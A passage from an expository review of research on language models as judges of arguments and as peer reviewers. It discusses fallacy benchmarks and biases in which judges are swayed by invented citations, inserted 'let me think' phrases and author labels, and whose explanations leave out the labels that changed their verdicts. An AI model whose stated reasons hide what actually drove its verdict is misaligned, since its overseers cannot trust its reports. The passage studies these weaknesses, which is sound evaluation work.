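| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

With the yes/no question, all three models flagged the carefully written same-scheme arguments less often than ordinary comments. So asking for the name of a fallacy seems to produce some of the false alarms. The lower rates are an improvement only if the models still catch real fallacies with the yes/no question. All three models also answered without reasoning first, whereas a developer using a strong model to review a report would normally let it reason.

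These detectors also could not tell whether a source was real, because the annotators and the models saw only the text of each argument. A named climatologist would pass this text-only test even if the writer had invented her, so assessing a report with citations would require checking its sources as well as asking the critical questions.

### Can a bad argument change a correct answer?

A model might recognise a fallacy when asked to look for one but still be persuaded by it at other times. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark that tests this with factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust.

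The test first checks that the model knows the most abundant element in Earth's crust, which is oxygen. It then presents the bare false claim that the answer is silicon. If the model accepts this, the test ends, because the model gave in without any argument. Otherwise, the model reads up to three fallacious arguments for silicon, such as that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so silicon must dominate the crust. It answers the question again after each one. The model counts as resisting if it never switches to the wrong answer, even if it says it is unsure.

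The full dataset has 1,952 questions and 19,492 arguments covering ten fallacies. These are some of the resistance rates on one set of questions:

| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man (attacking a distorted version of a view) | 46.3% | 61.5% | 86.5% |
| Equivocation (using a word in two senses) | 19.3% | 65.3% | 92.2% |
| Appeal to authority | 81.1% | 39.2% | 74.0% |
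| Red herring (changing the subject) | 90.4% | 85.1% | 96.5% |
| False cause | 83.8% | 80.0% | 94.6% |
| Average of all ten | 69.6% | 70.9% | 90.4% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models are especially vulnerable to fallacies of distraction and distortion. The Llama models' results for straw men and equivocation fit that conclusion, but the red herring belongs to the same group, and Llama 405B and GPT-4 resisted it better than any other fallacy on these questions. It seems safer to say that different models are vulnerable to different fallacies. A model's vulnerabilities can also vary with the questions. GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority only 39.2% of the time on this set but between 71% and 79% of the time on the other three.

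Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most of the fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2. All the models are now old, so these results may have little bearing on current ones.

The overall rates are also hard to attribute to bad reasoning, because the arguments used fabricated facts as well as true ones. A model that ignored the bare claim about silicon might change its answer because of the fabricated facts. Arguments with the same fabricated facts and no fallacy would have tested this. The comparisons between fallacies are more informative, since all ten arguments about a question could use the same facts.

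LoFa is easier than judging a report in one respect, because the model already has the right answer and can reject any argument against it. A model judging a report on phone bans usually doesn't have the answer to whether the bans raise scores, so it has to assess the argument itself.

### Do models and people rate arguments alike?

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on an existing collection of 1,271 arguments about 20 topics. Crowd workers had judged which argument was better, or whether the two tied, in 13,952 pairs on the logical, rhetorical and dialectical dimensions. Each model made the same comparisons three times, and a majority vote decided the final answer.

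The team converted the choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a strength γᵢ such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters performed best when its prompt included three worked examples. Its rankings had correlations of 0.327 to 0.477 with the human rankings, depending on the type of correlation. Prompting the same model to assess acceptability, relevance and sufficiency before answering worked no better than giving it the examples. Several smaller models had correlations close to zero.

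The paper also reports a kappa of up to 0.493, which it describes as moderate agreement. But on the same measure, random answers score 0.286, and always choosing the first argument scores between 0.414 and 0.442. An ordinary Cohen's kappa would be about zero for random answers and exactly zero for always choosing the first argument, so 0.493 can't have its usual meaning. On the logical dimension, the Llama model matched the crowd workers on 53.0% of pairs, and always choosing the first argument matched them on 48.3%. If the model chose the first and second arguments about equally often, chance agreement would be roughly 44% and an ordinary kappa about 0.16.

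Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so we don't know how often two workers would have made the same choice, or how high the model's agreement with them could have been. The correlations for the three dimensions were almost identical. The model may be equally good at judging all three, or both it and the workers may have been judging something more general, such as how well written the arguments were.

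Other studies suggest that people would not have agreed very well. According to *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), the first attempt to apply Wachsmuth's dimensions showed that even experts find them challenging to assess, and that crowd workers do comparably well. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts compared pairs of legal arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%), and would have agreed on about 90 if they had chosen at random.

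Disagreement like this limits the score that even a perfect judge could get. Suppose one argument in every legal pair really is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 100/180,

which gives *p* = 2/3. A judge that always chose the better argument would then match either expert on only 67% of pairs. A weaker judge that happened to share one expert's habits could match that expert more often. The experts were comparing persuasiveness, and they might agree more about cogency, especially with the kind of tailored written questions that helped the annotators in Zhao's study.

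Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison in *ArgBench*, testing 11 models on 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets. They grouped the tasks into five skills, including identifying an argument's parts, recognising patterns of reasoning, and assessing quality. For most tasks they used macro-F1, which averages a model's F1 scores across labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

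Judging quality was the hardest skill. The best model, GPT-4.1 with a few examples, scored 0.477 on it and 0.560 on reasoning, which includes naming fallacies. The real difference is probably larger, because most quality tasks have only two or three labels and are easier to guess. If labels were equally common, random guessing would average about 0.41 on the nine quality tasks and much less on the reasoning tasks, since some of those have seven or more labels.

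Training on human ratings helped only a little. One of the nine tasks uses Wachsmuth's data and requires a rating of low, medium or high. GPT-4.1 scored 0.504 on it without this training, and the best smaller model that Ajjour's team trained scored 0.562. Newer models may do better, but if experts also find these ratings hard to make, part of the shortfall will remain.

### How much weight does a source deserve?

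Even a judge that could recognise every scheme would need to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts claims, grounds, warrants and the other parts of Toulmin's scheme from a set of documents and displays them as a network. Users can add to the network, revise it and trace each part back to its source. The team demonstrated the system to a consultant, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist and asked them how they evaluate evidence in their own work.

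The experts recognised the parts of an argument, but they also relied on information that a link marked "supports" doesn't contain:

- The lawyer considered which court had made a decision and how recently. A ruling from the Supreme Court could outweigh a larger number of rulings from lower courts.
- The immunologist did not treat a paper as established evidence until it had passed peer review.
- The consultant worried about combining a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019.

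Vink and colleagues conclude that a system should record the role of each piece of evidence separately from its standing. They suggest that models collect details such as dates, methods and conflicting findings, and that experts decide how much those details matter. Their study can't show whether this division of labour is best. It involved four people from the researchers' own networks, each in a single session of about an hour, and it didn't test how well a model could weigh the details.

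A worked example in the paper shows what can go wrong when a judge only counts links. A researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing immunotherapy. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence that it does and 4 that it doesn't. But 12 of the 16 supporting pieces come from four studies in mice, while one of the opposing pieces comes from a large clinical trial, in which 27.7% of patients responded to the combination and 36.0% to the existing treatment alone.

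The mouse studies support the claim about patients only if their results carry over to people. None of the papers states that warrant, and one of the mouse studies warns that it may not hold. The researcher in the example therefore limits her claim to mice, where most of the evidence still applies.

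## Do citations and displays of reasoning sway an automated judge?

Automated judges often respond to features unrelated to an argument's quality. Researchers have changed judges' verdicts by adding invented references, phrases that imitate thinking, and labels describing the author. Judges also tend to give higher marks to conclusions that agree with their training. The effects vary greatly between models and tests, and some verdicts that researchers count as biased may be reasonable responses to limited information.

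### Counting changed verdicts

To measure a bias of this kind, a tester has a judge compare two answers before and after a controlled edit that changes only a surface feature. An unbiased judge should give the same verdict both times. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, call the share of unchanged verdicts the robustness rate:

robustness rate = (verdicts that stay the same after the edit) / (all verdicts)

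If 30 of 150 verdicts change after the edit, the robustness rate is 80%. Some of those 30 might have changed anyway, because the team used a setting that makes the judges' output partly random. The team therefore had each judge repeat its comparisons without the edit. If 10% of verdicts change on the repeat and 20% change after the edit, the edit accounts for roughly 10 percentage points.

The robustness rate counts changes in both directions, so a judge that penalizes references loses as much as one that rewards them. Accuracy shows the direction if one answer is known to be better, but it stays the same when changes cancel out, as when an edit makes 20 right verdicts wrong and 20 wrong verdicts right.

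### Invented references

Authority bias is the tendency to give a statement more credit because it appears to come from an authority, regardless of the evidence for it. According to Ye and colleagues, experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2024 showed that invented citations could make models' judgments less accurate. Ye and colleagues' framework, CALM, automates tests for authority bias and 11 other biases. In its authority test, a language model invents a plausible source for one of the two answers. One example adds a citation of a book on basic arithmetic to a short calculation that any reader could check without the book.

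The team tested six judges on 150 pairs of answers from collections of human preferences. This table converts their results into changed verdicts:

| Judge | Changed after adding a reference | Changed on a plain repeat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 points |
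| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 point |

The repeat figures come from a larger set of 439 pairs, so the differences are approximate. With only 150 pairs in the authority test, chance could explain the results for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, but probably not those for ChatGPT, GPT-4o or Qwen2. GPT-4-Turbo changed its judgment almost as often when the input stayed the same, so its robustness rate of 84.6% is weak evidence of bias.

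### Newer judges and warnings

All six of those judges are now old. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran an authority test on three more recent ones, using 500 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge had to choose between a correct answer in plain words and an incorrect one with invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon. The team also tried warning the judge about authority bias beforehand, and having it criticise its own verdict afterwards and then decide again. These are the shares of correct choices:

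| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-critique afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma did about as well as chance. The study doesn't report how the judges did on the same pairs without the citations, so hard questions could explain some of the errors. Another of its tests makes them less likely to be the main cause. The three judges chose correctly between 92.4% and 99.0% of the time on a test that also used 500 TruthfulQA items, with the wrong answer worded confidently and the right one hesitantly. The comparison isn't perfect, since cautious wording may hint at the right answer to a question about a misconception, but the scholarly additions probably caused most of the errors.

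With the ordinary prompt, Claude chose wrongly in 106 pairs. Self-critique corrected 28 of these, and a warning beforehand corrected 62. Judging by the totals, the warning also turned three correct verdicts into wrong ones. In a typical failed critique, Claude identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but reported no bias in its verdict because the wrong answer was still relevant to the question.

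The critique worked less well when its prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", which gave an accuracy of 80.8%. A prompt describing all seven biases in the study worked as well as one naming the right bias. A developer who doesn't know which bias to expect could therefore list several.

The citations always accompanied the wrong answer in this test, so a judge that marked down every cited answer would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether a warning makes judges more discerning or only more suspicious of citations, which matters when they assess well-sourced reports. Distinguishing the two would require pairs in which the correct answer has a genuine citation.

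### Displays of reasoning

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested whether text that merely looks like reasoning has a similar effect. Their benchmark, THEATER, covers 17 models, some of them standard language models and others reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The models chose between two options, which were either answers to a factual multiple-choice question or a pair from human preference data.

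In one set of tests, researchers inserted a short phrase between the options, such as "wait" or "let me think", and always put the wrong option second. On the preference data, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the worst cases. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, fell from 0.79 to 0.65. On factual questions, the drops were mostly between 2% and 9%.

In the other set, a passage after both options argued for the wrong one. The team wrote three kinds:

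- "Shallow reasoning" endorses the wrong option in a line or so. The paper's example says that most experts agree with it.
- "Deep reasoning" gives several steps. The example defends 2 + 2 = 5 by bringing in non-standard number systems.
- "Fake reflection" describes a change of mind, from the right option to the wrong one.

The shallow version was the most harmful. Reasoning models kept only 40% of their verdicts on the preference data after it, compared with 60% after fake reflection.

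These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than the name of the bias suggests. "Most experts agree" is an appeal to authority that hardly imitates reasoning at all. One of the short phrases, "on the second thought", sounds like a writer replacing the first option with the second. A judge should still have picked the right option, but it may have misread who was speaking rather than mistaken a bad argument for a good one. The deep version is a better test of whether judges mistake bad arguments for good ones, and it also lowered accuracy.

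Neither reasoning nor standard models were consistently more robust. When the cue was a short phrase, standard models kept about 10% more of their verdicts. When it was a longer passage, reasoning models were more robust on factual questions and standard models on preferences. Perhaps a reasoning model can work out the answer to a chemistry question and reject an argument against it, but has no equally firm answer to rely on when judging a preference. Some of the difference may also be noise, because the models ran with the same partly random setting as Ye's judges, and THEATER's robustness rate does not account for verdicts that would have changed on a repeat run without the cue.

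Asking the models to be careful helped only on factual questions. The team tried one prompt that warned against common fallacies and another that told the model to reflect on its own judgment. The prompts raised accuracy by 6% to 10% on chemistry questions with a short cue. They helped little on one set of preference data, and reflection sometimes lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 8%. Standard models' accuracy also fell in some cases, by up to 4% according to one passage of the paper and 12% according to another.

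Yin and colleagues tested warnings that worked better, but their questions also had definite answers. Judging whether a report's evidence is sufficient is probably closer to the preference task, so a warning that works on trivia may not work for that judgment.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

A judge may also reward an argument for reaching a conclusion that the judge's training favours. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6. Human raters gave both sentences 1, since neither offers any evidence. A bare assertion that matched a model's training could score 6 or 7 while a well-made argument for the opposite view scored 1 or 2, even when the researchers told the model to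 judge only the rhetoric.

The average effect is smaller than these examples suggest, but not trivial. Under one prompt, the average gap between harmful claims and their negations ranged from 0.78 to 2.56 points across the 12 models listed. The largest average gap in any condition was about 3.4 points. None of the four prompts the researchers tried removed the bias on harmful claims and misinformation.

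This resembles belief bias in syllogisms, but persuasiveness ratings can't be checked against a correct answer. A model could reasonably predict that a true statement will persuade more people than a false one. To address this objection, the team invented a man called Soriel Anvik, so that a model's ratings couldn't reflect the truth about him. After they trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect.

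Those are the most striking cases. The average shifts for the groups of arguments the team reports ranged from about 1.0 to 1.7 points. The training was also extreme, since the model went through the praise 40 times and the criticism 500 times. So the experiment shows that one-sided training can cause this bias, but not how much of it ordinary training causes.

The researchers found the same pattern when models marked essays and debates. GPT-4o mini rated well-written essays with harmful conclusions 2.76 points lower than essays with the same structure and acceptable conclusions, while Llama 3.1 8B rated them only 0.24 points lower. Whether a lower mark is a mistake depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. A lower mark for cogency may be justified, because cogency requires acceptable premises and an essay that argues well for a false conclusion probably has a false one. But the conclusion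 should not affect a mark for structure or style. The high scores for bare assertions are harder to defend, because a sentence with no premises can't be a cogent argument.

This bias can affect grounding too. In another of the study's tests, models had to judge a claim by a document that supported it. When the document conflicted with their training, some models relied on their training instead. On misinformation, OLMo-3-7B did this 19% of the time and Gemma-2-9b 90% of the time. An entailment check is supposed to report what the source supports, even if many users would be glad that a model refuses to endorse misinformation. A checker that relies on its training could mark an accurate summary of a mistaken source as unsupported.

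A tester could easily adapt the phone passage to check for this bias by leaving out the survey and writing two versions, one in which scores rise from 61 to 64 and the ban "therefore raised scores", and one in which they fall from 64 to 61 and the ban "therefore lowered scores". Both arguments lack a comparison with other schools, so they are equally weak. A judge that consistently gives one a higher mark for reasoning is probably responding to its conclusion.

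### Influences the explanation leaves out

Automated judges usually give reasons for their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reasons reveal bias in six models. They added a made-up label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", to each text in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. They then swapped the labels and checked whether the judge's choice changed and whether its reasons mentioned the label.

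The paper defines its verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report a net difference. If a judge picks the first text in 60 of 100 pairs when it has the newer date and in 30 when it has the older one, the shift is 30 points. This could mean 30 flips toward the newer date, or 40 toward it and 10 away, so the number of changed verdicts may be higher than the figure suggests. These are some of the results:

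| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift toward first label | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual | 2025 / 1950 | 30 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual | Expert / unknown source | 18 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 / 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated / uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | 2025 / 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
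| Qwen3-235B | Factual | Black / white author | −3 points | 46% |

The dates and the expert label never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations, although both affected its choices. The author's ethnicity appeared in almost half of Qwen's explanations, although that label made no clear difference to its verdicts. So the explanations don't reliably show which labels affected the verdicts.

The prompt may explain part of this. It asked for the chosen response and then a brief reason, so the models probably reached a verdict before writing their explanations. It also asked why the chosen response was better, and "it has a recent date" is not a natural answer. A judge that reasons before deciding might reveal more, but none of the results here test that.

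Other judges have mentioned the relevant feature and been influenced by it anyway. In a case study by Ye and colleagues, the judge openly preferred answers with citations, including fake ones. Zahraei and colleagues examined explanations for high scores (5 or more) given to bare assertions, and 88% of the explanations mentioned the lack of evidence. An editor reading such an explanation could easily conclude that the judge had taken the flaw into account.

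Attributing a claim to an expert can sway a judge even when the judge can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two judges inspected the results of moving a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also received a false warning attributed to an expert, and it deferred to the warning and marked the run as failed. This single example doesn't show how often this happens.

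### When an unopened citation is evidence

Preferring a text with citations is arguably often sensible. People routinely rely on references they haven't opened, and a writer who names a source gives readers a way to catch mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that correct answers to some kind of question have a citation 60% of the time and incorrect ones 30% of the time. A citation then doubles the odds that an answer is correct, for example from 1:1 to 2:1, even if nobody opens the source.

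A citation is not evidence that an answer is correct if wrong answers have citations just as often. If a system attaches one to 95% of its correct answers and 95% of its incorrect ones, seeing a citation doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct. Language models can produce references easily, and many of those in the deep research reports that Onweller's team tested failed a check for factual support. A citation whose source the judge hasn't opened is therefore likely to be weaker evidence in generated text than in a journal article, whose author has a reputation to lose.

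Some of the results on authority bias are more troubling than others. The judges in Ye's test compared answers from preference data, which might have been nearly equal in quality, and nobody told them that the references were invented. Letting a plausible reference break a near tie could be reasonable. The errors in Yin's test are harder to excuse, because the judges could usually tell which answer was right when the wrong one had no citations. An unfamiliar reference should not be enough to make a judge choose a claim it has good reason to think is false. Similarly, a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, but a judge has no such reason to prefer a story from 2025. Even so, the average shift across all the labels was larger for stories (23 points against 18).

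Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how seven models respond to true and false claims presented with a real citation, an invented citation or no citation. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points, and real citations raised it in six. If the models simply trusted citations, they should have made fewer errors on true claims that had one. The benchmark measures how models respond to a claim, not how they judge a text, so it is only indirect evidence about automated judges.

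The paper interprets this as models deferring to authority. That doesn't fit Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B very well, because invented citations also reduced their errors on false claims. A simpler explanation is that citations made these three models more suspicious of all claims, true or false. However, the automated judge that marked the responses gave only a yes or no, so the figures may mix denials of true claims with other kinds of mistake.

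About half the citations came from a different field than the claim, so suspicion would sometimes have been justified. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and 35.7% of those with a citation from another field, which suggests that whether the source fitted the claim affected its judgments, at least in law. But the journal's prestige made almost no difference to any model, although a reader who relied on citations without opening them would normally give a leading journal more weight than an obscure one.

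In the phone passage, a judge that can't open B could reasonably be somewhat more confident that scores rose from 61 to 64, because the writer has named a specific source. But it would be a mistake to rate the inference that the ban caused the rise any higher, because the citation doesn't supply the missing comparison with other schools. A developer could prevent this mistake by having the judge score the reasoning on a copy without citation markers and list sources it couldn't open as unverified instead of giving credit for them. The judge might still favour conclusions that agree with its training, so the developer would also need to test it with reversed conclusions.

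## Can automated reviewers find faulty reasoning in research papers?

Peer reviewers are supposed to check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its evidence, and some conferences and journals now give part of that work to language models. An automated reviewer takes a paper as input and returns a review, usually a set of comments and an overall score. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), one AI conference ran an automated reviewer on all 22,977 of its main submissions.

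In a controlled-edit test of twelve automated reviewers, none reacted significantly more to faulty reasoning than to harmless changes. But in Kim's study, scientists rated a newer automated reviewer's criticisms higher on average than those of the best human reviewer. Both results can be right, because a reviewer can make several good criticisms of a paper and still miss the step where its reasoning fails.

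### The logic of a paper

Dycke and Gurevych, who ran the controlled-edit test, model a paper as four layers:

- The method describes the experiment.
- The results are what the experiment produced.
- The conclusions interpret the results.
- The findings sum up the conclusions as a contribution to knowledge.

Each layer has to support the next. A finding is sound only if all its conclusions are sound and together support it, and a conclusion is sound only if the same is true of its results. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. In the phone passage, the method compares scores before and after the ban, the result is the change from 61 to 64, and the conclusion is that scores rose. Each of these steps supports the next, but the conclusion does not support the finding that the ban raised scores.

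Dycke and Gurevych inserted flaws into the results, findings and conclusions of papers. They left the methods unchanged because judging a method often takes outside knowledge, such as which comparisons a field expects. A reviewer can mostly check whether the results support the findings and conclusions using only the paper itself.

### Three kinds of planted flaw

These examples, slightly shortened, come from real papers in the test:

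| Edited layer | Original | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Spoken-LLM outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech models | Spoken-LLM outperforms all existing models |
| Conclusion | The method raised accuracy on a set of maths problems by 5% | It raised accuracy by 5%, with an even greater improvement of 7% observed |
| Result | ChatGPT had a consistency score of 0.907 | ChatGPT had a consistency score of 0.807 |

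A finding edit extends the finding beyond the conclusions, as the overclaims in ForceBench do. In a conclusion edit, a language model invents an experimental result and adds it to the conclusion. A result edit weakens or reverses a result but keeps a conclusion that depended on it.

GPT-4o-mini extracted the layers of each paper, edited the part of the argument that supported the paper's most important finding, and revised the rest of the text to match so that it still read smoothly. The 133 papers came from six AI and language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025. All had passed peer review, so their original reasoning was presumably mostly sound.

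The finished test had 391 flawed versions (about three per paper) and 540 harmless ones (about four per paper). The harmless edits changed more text on average (771 characters against 579), so a reviewer that responded only to the amount of change would have reacted more to the harmless versions.

### How the reviewers reacted

Nine of the twelve reviewers were general-purpose models given either a generic prompt or one that included the conference's reviewing guidelines. One was a system in which several models discuss the paper, and the other two were models trained on peer reviews.

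Dycke and Gurevych compared each reviewer's report on an edited paper with its report on the original. They counted the comments about the research logic, calculated the share of positive statements, and recorded the overall score. A reviewer that detected the flaws in the edited paper should have commented more on the logic, praised the paper less, and given it a lower score.

No reviewer showed a significant difference between flawed and harmless versions on any measure. Before correction for multiple tests, only two of the 36 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce.

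To rank the reviewers anyway, the study calculated a sensitivity score for each measure:

z = |average change after flaws − average change after harmless edits| / (standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits)

If flaws lower a reviewer's score for a paper by 0.3 points on average, harmless edits lower it by 0.1, and the standard deviation is 1, then z is 0.2. Reviewer2, one of the two reviewers trained on peer reviews, did best, averaging 0.126 over the three measures. GPT-4.1 came next with 0.078, and the lowest average was 0.018.

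Even these small numbers may overstate what the reviewers could do. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a reviewer that rated flawed papers more favorably would also get a positive score. If flaws and harmless edits had the same effect, random variation in samples of this size would still produce an average score of roughly 0.04 or 0.05. The median of the twelve reviewers was 0.052, so I would put little weight on their ranking.

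The study also included a simulated reviewer that had access to the flaws. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper for every version, and for the flawed versions it also added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. This simulated reviewer scored 1.702 and differed significantly on all three measures, which shows that the test can detect a reviewer that reports every flaw.

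However, 1.702 isn't a realistic target. The simulated reviewer's reports on harmless versions were paraphrases of one review, so they hardly varied, and the small standard deviation made z large. A real reviewer that noticed every flaw would probably score much lower, because its other comments would still vary between versions.

That variation is a problem in itself. The study compared each review with the same reviewer's report on a harmlessly edited copy of the paper, dividing the number of points they shared by the total number of distinct points in both. The ten reviewers tested averaged between 0.27 and 0.57. If each review makes ten points, 0.57 means about seven are shared, and 0.27 means about four. Some of the apparent variation comes from errors by GPT-4o-mini, which matched the points with 78% accuracy. But an author can't put much weight on any one comment when the review changes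 this much with the spelling or layout. Dycke and Gurevych recommend testing automated reviewers on several harmless versions of each paper and reporting the average.

### Could the test have missed something?

One reason for doubt is that the edits may not all have introduced real flaws. Three researchers examined 92 edited papers, based on 10 originals, and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement was low (0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance). For example, they disagreed about whether inserting the word "significant" made an unsupported statistical claim.

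Some of the flaws are also small. A careful reader might notice that a table gives 0.807 instead of the original 0.907 and still not lower the paper's score. The study had no human reviewers, so we don't know how much people would have reacted to the same edits. Some of the automated reviewers may not have received the flawed passage, because the researchers left out appendices and shortened papers that were too long for a model to process reliably.

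The three measures also track changes in the review as a whole, not whether it mentions the planted flaw. Suppose a reviewer always lists four weaknesses. If it replaces another complaint about the research logic with the planted flaw, the number of comments on logic and the share of positive statements stay the same, and the score might too. In *BadScientist*, automated reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still recommended accepting it. Searching each review for the planted flaw would have caught this kind of reaction.

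The test could also miss a modest ability. If a reviewer noticed one flaw in five, and noticing a flaw shifted its review by half a standard deviation, the average shift would be only 0.1 standard deviations. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, a shift that small would not be statistically significant more than half the time. So the study is good evidence that these reviewers didn't reliably react to faulty reasoning, but it doesn't show that they never noticed any.

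Finally, the models are old. Dycke and Gurevych published their journal paper in 2026, but they generated the reviews with commercial models, such as GPT-4.1, between May and July 2025. Reviewer2 is based on Llama 2, which is even older.

### When scientists mark the reviews

Kim and colleagues tested newer models on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. They also collected the human reviews that the journals had published. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen. The models worked as agents, with tools to open supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web.

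The team split every review into single criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of them. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if the rating was above 0, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance, and came with enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

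| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong more often than the top-rated human's, but the correct ones were more significant. Its lead of about 12 points over that human on the combined measure is statistically significant, while the other two models' leads are not. According to the abstract, all three models also beat the lowest-rated human on every dimension. In the table, however, none of the differences in correctness is statistically significant, and Gemini's figure for evidence is slightly lower than that human's.

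A percentage score favours a reviewer who makes only a few strong points. The models could list at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and often pointed out typos and other small errors. In total, the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. An author might well prefer the human review, with its extra minor comments, to a shorter one with a better average. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases and preferred the human in the rest.

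Kim's team see the limit of five as a stricter test because it gives the models fewer chances to say something useful. The limit does make a high total harder to reach, but probably not a high percentage. When the team raised the limit to 15 for GPT-5.4 in a later version of their reviewer, the share of fully positive criticisms rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%, which is some evidence against my view. An automated judge gave those marks, so they are not comparable with the table.

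The ratings are also less certain than the size of the study suggests. A second expert rated the criticisms of 27 papers. The two experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because they rarely agreed on which criticisms were wrong. From these figures, I estimate that when at least one expert called a criticism incorrect, both did so only about one time in five. They agreed 59.9% of the time on significance, which was rated on a three-level scale and largely accounts for GPT-5.2's lead.

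### Shared habits and weaknesses

Any two automated reviewers made the same criticisms much more often than two humans did. Kim's team paired each criticism of a paper with every criticism by another reviewer, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the two made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two models matched, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans. An editor who replaced three human reviewers with three models would therefore get less varied criticism. Together, the three models commented on 83% of the things that a human reviewer commented on, but made only 46% of the human's criticisms.

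A single model raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human did (26%). Roughly a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and the experts judged 82% of those correct.

Kim's team used the experts' written comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses in the automated reviews. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms (54 comments). For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis, but the expert explained that physicists at CERN keep this material internally. The next most common was harshness or demands beyond the paper's scope (46 comments). The team describe these weaknesses as ones that humans don't share, but they built the list from comments about the models, so it can't show how often human reviewers have the same faults.

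Models can also reason from false premises about what a paper contains. In 37 comments, experts complained that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines and gave its equation. The objection would have been a good one if the paper had omitted the correction. Kim's team attribute such errors to the way agents condense what they have read when their context fills up, which can lose details from a long paper.

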